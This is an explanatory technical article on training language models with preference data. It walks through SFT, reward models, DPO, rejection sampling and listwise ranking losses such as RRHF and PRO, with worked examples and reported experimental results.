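# Training language models on all their sampled responses: ranking losses and reward-weighted supervised losses

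## What does preference-based alignment do with the responses it samples?

After a language model is pretrained on large amounts of text, preference-based alignment changes how it answers by using judgments from people or another AI model about which responses are better. In a typical round, developers sample several responses to a prompt and score or rank them. Many pipelines then train only on the best response, or on one better response and one worse, and discard the rest. Other training objectives use the whole set. These include ranking losses, which train the model to reproduce the order of the responses, and reward-weighted supervised losses, which weight each response by its score.

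A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole response *y* to a prompt *x* is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, written π(*y*|*x*).

### Imitation, rewards and the penalty for drift

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect prompts with good responses and raise the log-probability of each response, which amounts to minimising

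$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi(y \mid x) = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where *y*ₜ is the token at position *t*. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this as the loss of pretraining with the prompt masked out, so that the model trains on the answer and not on the user's question. SFT is imitation. Every response in the dataset is one to copy, and the only thing to do with a poor response is to leave it out.

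Comparisons between responses are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). A reward model turns those comparisons into numbers. It is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single score, *r*(*x*, *y*), for a prompt and a response. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links the scores to the choices people make:

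$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

The left side is the probability that a judge prefers *y*₁ to *y*₂, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the scores of the two responses. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) rises from 0 to 1 as *z* increases. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves it unchanged.

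Suppose a model produces four responses, A, B, C and D, to one prompt, and the reward model scores them 2, 1, 0 and −1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a judge prefers A to B 73% of the time, to C 88% and to D 95%. Developers fit the reward model by minimising −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*_w) − *r*(*x*, *y*_l)) over many comparisons, where *y*_w is the winning response and *y*_l the losing one.

Reward model training can use every sampled response. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, for which labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. That gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, and the researchers trained the reward model on all of them. When they shuffled the pairs into the dataset as separate items, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, so they had to keep the pairs from each ranking together. The labelers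 agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which is a good reason to treat a preference as a probability rather than a fixed fact about two texts.

Developers then want a policy whose responses score well. They cannot simply push the reward as high as it will go, because a reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those it was fitted to. The standard goal therefore subtracts a penalty for drift:

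$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the starting model, normally the SFT model. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. Beta sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety, since without it the policy can collapse onto a single high-reward answer. OpenAI pursued this goal for InstructGPT with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples new responses throughout training and learns from each one.

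The goal has an exact solution. Dividing it by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of log(π/π_ref) − *r*/β. That average equals the KL divergence between π and one particular distribution, plus a term that does not depend on π. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is that distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

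*Z*(*x*) is the sum of π_ref(*y*|*x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. For a language model, the sum includes every text the model could write, so even estimating it takes a lot of computation.

In the example, with beta at 1, each extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds against another response by e, or about 2.7. The optimal policy therefore multiplies the reference model's odds of A against D by about 20, and its odds of B against C by about 2.7. It sets a target for the middling responses as well as the best and worst.

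### How DPO follows from the goal

Rafailov and colleagues used this solution to train a language model without a separate reward model. The derivation of their method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), takes three steps.

1. Take logarithms of the solution and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = s^*(y) + \beta \log Z(x), \quad \text{where} \quad s^*(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

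2. Put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. Both responses answer the same prompt, so they share the same *Z*(*x*), and the troublesome term cancels in the subtraction:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(s^*(y_w) - s^*(y_l)\big)$$

3. Replace the unknown optimal policy with the policy under training, and choose its parameters to make the observed preferences as probable as possible. That means minimising

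$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)$$

Here *s*(*y*) = β log(π(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*)) is the log-ratio of a response, also called its implicit reward. It measures how far training has moved the response's probability from its value under the reference model. The DPO loss is thus the reward model's loss with log-ratios in place of scores.

The gradient gives a more concrete picture. Each training step moves the policy's parameters in the direction

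$$\beta\, \sigma\big(s(y_l) - s(y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The bracketed term raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's. The factor σ(*s*(*y*_l) − *s*(*y*_w)) is near 1 when the log-ratios rank the pair incorrectly, and near 0 when they rank it correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this factor could make the model degenerate.

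As first described, DPO discards no responses. In the 2023 paper's outline, developers sample two completions for each prompt and ask people which is better, so the loss uses both. The paper also derives a version for longer rankings, which Lambert says is far less used in practice. Developers discard responses when they sample more than two per prompt but still use the two-response loss.

### How a list shrinks to one or two responses

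Sampling several responses and taking the best is an old and effective technique. In best-of-*n* sampling, a system generates *n* responses to a user's prompt, scores them with a reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. The model itself does not change, so the system must generate *n* responses for every prompt. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning moves the extra sampling into training. Developers generate and score the responses in advance, then run SFT on the best ones, so that a single sample from the new model comes closer to the old model's best of *n*.

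In a well-known early case, *Llama 2* (2023), Meta sampled several outputs per prompt, selected the one with the highest reward and fine-tuned the model on it. Up to the fourth version of the chat model, this was Meta's only method of learning from the reward model. Later versions added PPO. Lambert's textbook (November 2026 edition) lists the same method as a stage in the recipe for DeepSeek R1, a later reasoning model, where it helped build a fine-tuning set of about 800,000 samples.

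These pipelines leave most of the responses they generate out of the training loss. Lambert reports that successful implementations generate 10 to 30 or more completions per prompt, so keeping one means discarding at least 90% of them. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) kept the best of every 32 responses and collected 2,048 of these in each round, which implies generating more than 65,000 responses per round.

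The selection rule can also remove whole prompts. Lambert works through a table of five prompts with four completions each. Taking the top completion for each prompt keeps all five prompts. Taking the five completions with the highest rewards overall keeps two for the third prompt and none for the fifth, whose best completion scores only 0.6.

When answers are either right or wrong, a correctness test can replace the reward model. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), which concerns factual question answering, included a rejection-sampling baseline that sampled five responses per question and picked one correct response at random as the target. The other responses, right or wrong, went unused. If all five were wrong, the question was dropped for that round. This rule discards the most data on the hardest questions, where the model produces many wrong responses but no correct one to imitate.

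DPO keeps one loser as well, and teams choose it in different ways. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) started from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of 64,000 prompts with four responses each, rated by GPT-4. They took the highest-scoring response as the winner and picked the loser at random from the other three, rather than using the lowest-scoring one, to encourage diversity and make the objective harder. Training used half of the roughly 256,000 rated responses.

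*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) applied the same rule to 120,000 prompts. It sampled several responses per prompt from the SFT model, scored them with a large reward model, and paired the best response with a random one. In *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), the winner is the best of *n* samples and the loser is the worst of five random ones. Raising *n* improves the winner, but the loss still uses only two responses.

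The practice is still in use. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (October 2026) describes a family of Japanese and English models that went through SFT and DPO but no reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the developers sampled four responses from the SFT model, and a judge model scored most of them for helpfulness from 1 to 10. The developers used the highest-scoring response as the winner and the lowest-scoring as the loser, with up to two losers when scores tied.

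Further filters on the helpfulness data required the best score to exceed 6, the gap between best and worst to be at least 2, and neither response to be more than one and a half times as long as the other. Under these rules, a prompt whose four responses score 9, 9, 8 and 8 contributes nothing, although the judge has rated all four as good. About 155,000 pairs remained for the smaller model and 144,000 for the larger. The filters are sensible because a one-point gap from an AI judge may be noise and a judge may favour longer responses. But a pipeline whose loss accepts only a clear winner and a clear loser has to discard many of the responses it samples.

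In *LiPO*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) observed that almost all popular methods used only pairs of responses. They noted that human feedback often comes as a ranked list, because a rater who has read the prompt once can judge several answers with little extra effort.

### Who wrote the responses

The pipelines also differ in where their responses come from. A response is on-policy if the current policy generated it, and off-policy if it came from an earlier version of the policy, another model or a person. Zephyr's training pairs were off-policy from the start because other models had generated them. LLM-jp-4's pairs were on-policy only for the first update, because the SFT model generated every response before DPO began and the policy moved away from that model with each step.

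Pipelines that repeat the cycle can return to on-policy data by sampling again from the latest model, as *Beyond Reasoning* does in each of up to 15 rounds. Responses sampled from one model can also be used to train others, for which they are off-policy. *Llama 2* ran rejection sampling only with its 70-billion-parameter model, then fine-tuned the smaller models on the selected responses.

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes whether a method draws new samples during training from whether its loss lowers the probability of any response. Standard DPO lowers the probability of the rejected response but draws no new samples during training. Repeated best-of-*n* fine-tuning draws new samples, but its loss only raises the probability of responses. PPO draws new samples and lowers the probability of some responses.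 The distinction matters for any method that keeps the whole list of responses, because the list may include some that the current policy would almost never write.

### Four responses under the standard methods

The earlier example lacks only the policy's own probabilities. Suppose the policy starts out equal to the reference model, so every log-ratio is log 1 = 0, and beta is still 1. The last three rows of the table show each method's push on each response in the first training step, which is the number that multiplies the gradient of the response's log-probability. A positive number pushes the response's probability up, a negative number pushes it down, and a zero means the response doesn't contribute to the update.

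| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Average log-probability per token | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −0.9 |
| Log-ratio at the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DPO, best against a random other (here C) | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| DPO, best against worst | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Per token, the policy gives B the highest probability and D the next highest, although D has the lowest reward of the four. This mismatch does not affect the DPO loss at the start, because DPO compares log-ratios and all of them are zero. It would affect a loss that compares raw probabilities, since D starts with a higher probability than A.

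Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains only on A, the response with the highest reward. It discards B just as it discards D, although a judge would prefer B to A about one time in four. If the method instead accepted any response above a threshold, for example a reward of at least 1, A and B would both pass, and the rule from *Beyond Reasoning* would then pick one of them at random.

DPO trains on A and one other response. The factor σ(0) is one half for every pair, so DPO gives the pair the same weight whether the rejected response is B, one point behind, or D, three points behind. If B is drawn at random, training lowers the probability of the second-best response and leaves the two worst alone. Pairing A with D avoids this but leaves B and C out of the loss. Either way, two of the four responses go unused, even though the developers generated and scored them.

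A ranking loss uses all four responses by training the policy to score A above B, B above C and C above D. Reward-weighted SFT keeps the imitation loss but multiplies each response's log-probability by a weight computed from its reward, so A counts most and D very little. If the poorer responses have negative weights, training lowers their probability while raising that of the better ones.

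## What can the lower-ranked responses teach?

The simplest argument for using the discarded responses is that it makes better use of computation and human effort. *RIFT* (2026), which proposes a reward-weighted form of fine-tuning, argues that rejection-sampling fine-tuning wastes the computation spent on rejected responses and loses information about how the model fails. Human labelers also save effort when they compare several responses to a prompt because, as Liu and colleagues noted, they read the prompt only once. For the same reason, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) asked people to pick the best of four responses.

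Training on all four responses takes roughly four times as much computation per prompt as SFT on the best one, and twice as much as DPO on a pair, because each response in the loss needs its own forward and backward pass through the model. This reduces the saving from using every response, since a team with plenty of prompts could use that computation on new prompts instead. The argument that training on all the responses is economical is therefore strongest when prompts or labels are scarce, and it depends on the extra responses containing something the best one lacks.

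### How much a ranking adds

If all 24 possible orders of four responses are equally likely beforehand, learning the right one gives log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits of information. Learning only which response is best gives 2 bits, and comparing two responses gives 1 bit. DPO on the best and worst responses gets only that 1 bit, because its loss doesn't use the fact that the other two rank between them.

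A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons but carries less than 6 bits of information, because some comparisons follow from others. If A beats B and B beats C, a consistent ranking must put A above C. This redundancy grows with the length of the list. Nine responses form 36 pairs, but their full order carries only about 18.5 bits.

These figures also assume a judge who never errs. In the running example, a Bradley-Terry judge prefers A to D 95% of the time, so comparing them once gives about 0.7 bits of information about which is better. For neighbours in the ranking, which are one point apart, the judge picks the better response 73% of the time, and a comparison gives only about 0.16 bits. Three of the six pairs are neighbours. Keeping only the best-against-worst pair therefore loses less usable information than the count of possible orders suggests.

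The overlap explains why OpenAI's researchers had to keep the pairs from each ranking together when they trained the InstructGPT reward model. With the pairs shuffled separately, each response in a ranking of *K* could take part in *K* − 1 gradient updates during one pass, or eight for a list of nine. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, these repeats did the same damage as extra passes over the data. The researchers instead put all the pairs from a prompt into one batch element and averaged their losses:

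$$L = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(w,l)} \log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

The sum runs over every pair in the ranking, with *w* the preferred response and *l* the other. All the pairs now contribute to the same update. Dividing by the number of pairs stops a prompt with nine responses from counting six times as much as a prompt with four. The method also takes less compute, because the reward model scores each response once and reuses the score in every comparison. With this change, the reward model stopped overfitting, and its accuracy on held-out comparisons improved considerably.

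None of this settles whether a policy should train on the whole ranking too, since InstructGPT's own policy never did.

### Imitating the best response can promote the worst

SFT on only the best responses can also make bad ones more probable. Probabilities sum to one, so raising the probability of a good response must lower that of others, but these need not be the bad ones. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small pretrained model, on only the chosen responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences between dialogue responses. The log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses rose together, and rejected responses sometimes ended up more probable than chosen ones.

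Hong and colleagues attribute this to the SFT loss, which raises the probability of each correct token but has no term that penalizes the rejected response. That is only part of the explanation, since raising one token's probability lowers the probability of the alternatives at the same position. Generalization probably explains the rest, because two responses to the same prompt tend to share a topic, vocabulary and format, and training on one makes all three more likely.

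OPT-350M had not gone through SFT, so it may just have been learning what dialogue looks like. But Tajwar and colleagues saw the same effect in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already gone through SFT. Training it only on preferred responses raised the probability of both the preferred and the rejected responses.

DPO subtracts the gradient for the lower-ranked response from the gradient for the higher-ranked one. Much of what the two responses have in common cancels, so the update depends more on how they differ. A poor response can therefore be useful in training even though the model shouldn't imitate it.

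### Lowering bad responses

Tajwar and colleagues call a training signal that lowers a response's probability a negative gradient. DPO applies one to the losing response. PPO does too, because it usually normalizes rewards around their average, which gives below-average responses negative scores.

Their first experiments used a toy problem in which the prompt was a single token and the response was ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100. The researchers placed the highest rewards either near what the reference model usually wrote or far from it. They then compared four ways of learning from a fixed set of responses, with ten samples per prompt:

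- Best-of-ten fine-tuning imitated only the top response.
- Reward-weighted regression imitated all ten, with larger positive weights for higher rewards.
- IPO, a relative of DPO with a squared loss, trained on pairs of better and worse responses drawn from the ten.
- Best-of-ten with a penalty imitated the top response and lowered the probability of the other nine.

IPO and the penalized version learned better policies than the two imitation methods, with the largest advantage when the reference model rarely wrote the high-reward responses. Adding the penalty improved best-of-ten fine-tuning in both settings, using samples that the plain version had discarded. Reward-weighted regression also kept all ten samples but did worse than IPO, which suggests that the gain came from lowering the probability of poor responses, and that including them was not enough. Because the penalty's loss could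 decrease without limit, the researchers stopped lowering a response's probability once it fell below a threshold.

The next experiments used language models and artificial rewards based on length. When the reward favoured the shortest possible responses, DPO clearly beat SFT trained on the preferred responses. It also won when the researchers truncated most of the training responses, so that the data no longer resembled the reference model's own output. When the reward favoured the dataset's average length, which the model already tended to produce, all the methods performed about equally well.

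The same pattern appeared with realistic preference data. The researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for preference learning, and the Mistral model on UltraFeedback. In both cases, DPO raised the score from a separate reward model more than SFT on the preferred responses did. These runs used one pair per prompt, so they show that a rejected response can help, but they do not test whether B and C add anything once A and D are in the loss.

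When DPO makes rejected responses less likely, it does not always make preferred ones more likely. In the Mistral run, preferred responses became more likely and rejected ones less likely. In the Pythia run, both became less likely, and other responses became more likely. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that the UltraFeedback responses used in the Mistral run were easier to separate because they came from models of different ability, and that Mistral, the larger model, had more capacity to separate them.

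They also tested fresh samples from the current policy, and the table gives results for methods with and without them. "IPO" applies to the toy problem and "DPO" to the length tasks, where shorter is better.

| Method | Draws new samples | Lowers poor responses | Toy reward | Length, original data | Length, truncated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO/IPO | No | Yes | 0.82 | 1.0 | 11.8 |
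| Reward-weighted regression | Yes | No | 0.88 | 65.5 | 15.8 |
| PPO | Yes | Yes | 0.92 | 20.5 | 15.8 |
| On-policy DPO/IPO | Yes | Yes | 0.92 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

On-policy DPO did best or tied for best in every column. It took 0.4 hours on each length task, compared with 4.8 hours or more for PPO and 15.5 hours for reward-weighted regression. Results for some methods varied widely between runs, so the smaller differences mean little. In the length tasks, reward-weighted regression used only one response per prompt, so its poor result there is weak evidence against weighting a whole list of responses.

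New samples, like negative gradients, helped most when the reference model seldom produced the best responses. If good responses are already common, SFT on a filtered dataset may be enough.

### Why it can be faster than imitation

The theoretical part of the paper compares two ways of moving a distribution *p* towards a target *q*. Weighted imitation minimizes the forward KL divergence, KL(*q*‖*p*), while reinforcement learning minimizes the reverse, KL(*p*‖*q*). If the model can adjust each response separately, one gradient step of size η changes the log-probability of *y* by

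$$\text{forward: } \eta\,[q(y) - p(y)] \qquad \text{reverse: } \eta\, p(y)\left[\log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)} + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)\right]$$

plus a constant that is the same for every response.

Suppose two responses each have probability 0.1, and their targets are 0.2 and 0.001. One forward step widens the gap between their log-probabilities by about 0.2η. One reverse step widens it by about 0.53η, because the logarithm of a target near zero is a large negative number. But the reverse update is also proportional to the current probability. If both responses started at 0.001, the reverse step would widen the gap by only 0.005η, while the forward step would still widen it by about 0.2η, nearly 40 times as much. The reverse step is therefore faster only for responses the model already writes fairly often.

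For DPO-style losses, Tajwar and colleagues prove only that, for any preferred response, there is some rejected response whose negative gradient widens the gap between the two at least as fast as imitation alone. They do not prove this for every rejected response in the list.

### When the best response is enough

Filtering out the lower-ranked responses has practical advantages. *SuperHF* (2023) describes SFT on preferred responses as established and stable, although a reward model uses the same comparisons more efficiently. SFT also avoids the instability that negative weights can cause. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) found that rejected responses can dominate the DPO loss and hinder learning from the preferred ones.

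A model may also learn most of what it needs from the best response. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model, and used five responses of different quality for each prompt. They measured the results with AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's. The starting model scored 12.7.

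With the best UltraFeedback response as the winner, DPO scored 36.5 when the loser was the worst response and 33.6 when it was the second best. Changing the winner had a much larger effect. With the worst response still as the loser, using the second-worst response as the winner lowered the score to 25.8. Plain SFT on the best responses scored 35.8, and DPO with those same winners and freshly sampled losers scored 37.6, so the losers added only 1.8 points.

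This is strong evidence for filtering, but Pan and colleagues' pool included responses from other models, and the best ones were well above what the starting model could do. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) studied preferred responses that were no better than the model's own, by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of responses from weaker models. The model averaged 63.9 over eight benchmarks before this training, 56.1 after SFT on the preferred responses, and 64.5 after DPO on the full pairs instead.

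Geng and colleagues then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which Pan and colleagues also used, to prefer responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model over those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The model's average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which relied on much stronger models, gave 63.0.

The two results are compatible. If the winner is far better than the model's own responses, it is worth imitating, and the loser adds little. If the winner is no better than what the model already writes, the useful information is in the difference between winner and loser. Rejection sampling from the current policy falls between these cases, since its winner is better than the model's average response but still one the model could produce. Geng and colleagues came closer to that setting when they paired the Llama model's own answers with those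 of a smaller model. SFT on the Llama model's own answers lowered the average by 1.2 points, while DPO raised it by only 0.4.

Training on contrasts between responses can also make a model worse, as it did when Tülu was trained to prefer a 72-billion-parameter model's responses over those of a 32-billion or 14-billion one. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was lowering the probability of responses better than Tülu's own. Training on a ranked list carries the same risk, because the second-best response may be one the model should write more often.

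### Style, length and useful mistakes

A lower-ranked response may differ from the best in ways that have little to do with quality, and training can exaggerate those differences. Geng and colleagues showed an extreme case with bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct originally averaged 5.9 headings per response. After DPO on pairs in which the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two, it averaged 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. When both responses in each pair had three headings, the average after training was almost unchanged, at 6.1. If the better responses in a ranking also tend to be longer, training could exaggerate length in the same way.

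When answers can be marked right or wrong, models can learn from their mistakes. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained two models on mathematics only by penalizing wrong answers. The results often matched or beat those of two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, the second of which compares several responses to the same prompt. Rewarding only correct answers improved the chance of success on one attempt but reduced the chance that at least one of many attempts would succeed, because the answers became less varied. These results support the case against pure imitation, at least where a checker can reliably identify wrong answers.

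A model may learn more from a near miss than from an obvious failure. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) reports that, during one critical phase of training, an additional negative example could improve accuracy ten times as much as an additional positive one. Plausible but incorrect answers were much more effective than other negatives. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) builds on this by training a separate model to produce wrong answers with convincing reasoning. If near misses are more useful, the worst response in a ranked list may not always be the best choice for the loser.

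Near misses can also contain sound reasoning. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) compared SFT on 19,000 correct answers with SFT on 19,000 incorrect ones, all long reasoning traces from an open R1 dataset. Because the incorrect traces included sound steps and attempts at self-correction, training on them still brought substantial gains, though 5–10% less than training on the correct ones. Standard DPO penalizes every token of such a response. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) weakens the penalty on tokens whose gradients point in the same direction as the preferred response's gradient. With a low beta, which lets the policy move further from the reference model, standard DPO deteriorated sharply while GAW-PO continued to improve.

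## How does a ranking loss train a model on a whole list?

A ranking loss uses the policy to score each response and penalizes the policy when the scores rank the responses in a different order than the rewards do. The score may be the response's log-probability, usually averaged over its tokens so that long responses don't score lower just for being long, or it may be the log-ratio that DPO uses. In the running example, before training, the average log-probabilities rank the responses in the wrong order (B, D, A, C), and the four log-ratios are equal.

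### Correcting pairs in the wrong order

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, built an early list loss from average log-probabilities. With *p*ᵢ for the average log-probability of response *i* and *r*ᵢ for its reward, the ranking part is

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\; p_i - p_j)$$

Each term compares a worse response *i* with a better response *j*. The term is zero if the better response has the higher score, and otherwise equals the gap between the two scores. A loss with this flat-then-sloping shape is called a hinge loss.

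Three of the six pairs in the example start in the wrong order. B scores 0.2 above A, D scores 0.1 above A, and D scores 0.3 above C, so the loss is the sum of these gaps, 0.6. Each of these pairs pushes its better response up by one unit and its worse response down by one. The pushes add up to +2 for A, −1 for B, +1 for C and −2 for D. B, the second-best response, goes down because it starts above A, and C, the third-best, goes up because it starts below D.

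The push is the same however large the mistake. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes this as a binary signal of whether a pair is out of order. Once A is ahead of B by any amount, that pair adds nothing to the loss. An earlier ranking loss for summarization required a wider margin between responses further apart in the ranking. Yuan and colleagues left the margin out because they got good results without it and tuning it took time.

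The ranking loss depends only on differences between scores, so a policy could bring it to zero while making all four responses very unlikely. RRHF therefore adds the ordinary SFT loss on the response with the highest reward. The two losses have equal weight, and preliminary runs that multiplied the ranking loss by 10 or 100 did worse. Because sampling and scoring happen before training, training needs only one model in memory, compared with four for PPO.

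Yuan and colleagues tested RRHF on the HH dialogue data with Alpaca-7B, a LLaMA model trained to follow instructions. Each prompt had six responses, four from the model and two from the dataset, and a reward model ranked them. Alpaca's own answers had an average reward of −1.18. RRHF raised this to −1.03 with diversity-promoting beam search and to −0.96 with random sampling. PPO also reached −1.03. When people compared responses from RRHF and PPO, RRHF won 27 times, tied 48 and lost 25.

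RRHF thus matched PPO with a much simpler training setup. The human comparison is better evidence of this than the reward scores, because the same reward model ranked the training responses and scored the results. The results depended heavily on the quality of the sampled responses, and the trained model's average reward was usually close to that of the best response in each training list.

The ranking term seems to matter, even though that last finding suggests that RRHF might simply be imitating the best response. Removing the term from a run that used plain beam search lowered the reward from −1.03 to −1.14. Imitation alone had therefore improved on Alpaca by only 0.04, and the ranking term added the other 0.11. Three repeats of a similar run differed by no more than 0.04, so noise is unlikely to explain the drop.

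### Comparing every pair smoothly

The logistic function from DPO can replace the hinge. Applied to every pair in the list, the loss is

$$L_{\text{pairs}} = \sum_{i \succ j} \log\big(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\big)$$

where *s* is the log-ratio and *i* ≻ *j* means that response *i* ranks above response *j*. This is the DPO loss summed over all six pairs. It has the same form as the InstructGPT reward model's loss, with log-ratios in place of the reward model's scores.

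At the start, each of the six pairs contributes ln 2, for a total of about 4.16. Each pair pushes its better response up by 0.5 and its worse response down by 0.5. A wins all three of its comparisons and gets +1.5. B wins two and loses one, for +0.5, and C and D get −0.5 and −1.5. Unlike RRHF's hinge, this loss keeps pushing after a pair is in the right order, but the push shrinks as the gap grows. It is 0.27 when the better response leads by one unit and 0.05 when it leads by three.

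The sum does not account for the overlap between the six comparisons. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) argues that this makes the sum statistically less efficient than a loss based on the probability of the whole ranking.

### Picking the best, then the next best

The Plackett-Luce model gives such a probability. It describes a judge who picks the best response from the full list, then the best of those that remain, and so on until one is left. In each round, the chance of picking a response is proportional to the exponential of its reward. With two responses, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

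With the rewards in the example, the judge picks A first 64% of the time, then B over C and D 67% of the time, then C over D 73% of the time. Multiplying these probabilities shows that even a judge who follows the true rewards would produce the "correct" ranking of A, B, C, D only 31% of the time.

Rafailov and colleagues turned this model into a training loss as they had done for pairs, by putting log-ratios in place of rewards. The term containing *Z*(*x*) cancels here too. If the responses are numbered from best to worst, listwise DPO minimises

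$$L_{\text{PL}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{s_j}}$$

When four responses have equal scores, the correct order has a probability of 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/24, so the loss starts at ln 24, about 3.18. In each round, the loss pushes the chosen response's score up in proportion to one minus its current probability, and pushes every other remaining response's score down in proportion to that response's own probability.

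| Round | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick A from four | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Pick B from three | 0 | +0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Pick C from two | 0 | 0 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Total | +0.75 | +0.42 | −0.08 | −1.08 |

D gets the hardest push because it loses every round, and each round has fewer losers to share the penalty, while A wins once and then leaves the list. The imbalance grows with the length of the list. With eight responses, the best starts with a push of +0.88 and the worst with −1.72. The imbalance follows from the assumption that the judge picks the best response first. If the judge repeatedly removed the worst response instead, the pattern would reverse and A would get the hardest push.

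### PRO: the same choices with raw probabilities

*Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses this sequence of choices in a method called PRO. PRO scores responses by average log-probability, as RRHF does, so it needs no reference model. In the example, its ranking loss starts at 3.22, close to the 3.18 it would be if all four scores were equal. The pushes are +0.76 for A, +0.32 for B, +0.12 for C and −1.19 for D. The loss now pushes C up because C starts as the least probable of the four.

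PRO also adds SFT on the best response, with a weight that rises from 0.05 for lists of two to 0.8 for lists of five. When a reward model is available, PRO scales each contrast by the reward gap, so a response nearly as good as the winner gets a lighter penalty.

Song and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on HH-RLHF, which has two responses per prompt. They made longer lists by adding a response from Alpaca or ChatGPT. One reward model ranked the lists and a different one graded the results, which avoids the circularity in the RRHF test. The table gives average rewards on a scale from 0 to 100.

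| Method | Two original responses | Plus one from Alpaca | Plus one from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the best response | 48.8 | 57.7 | 63.8 |
| RRHF | 52.3 | 55.4 | 63.1 |
| DPO | 52.8 | 59.3 | 64.1 |
| PRO, first choice only | – | 58.1 | 67.8 |
| PRO | 55.4 | 58.7 | 68.0 |

PRO did best in two of the three settings, and DPO scored slightly higher in the one that added a third response from Alpaca. The form of the ranking loss cannot explain all of PRO's lead, because PRO scored 2.6 points above DPO even with two responses, where the Plackett-Luce and Bradley-Terry models are identical. That difference must come from the way PRO scores responses, from the SFT term or from tuning.

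Song and colleagues tested this more directly with an ablation that kept the first choice, in which the best response competes with all the others, and removed the later one. The reward fell by 0.6 points with Alpaca's responses and by 0.2 with ChatGPT's. With ChatGPT's responses, the first choice alone accounted for 3.9 of the 4.1 points that PRO gained over SFT on the best response. Learning which of the lower-ranked responses was better added little, although a list of three has only one such comparison.

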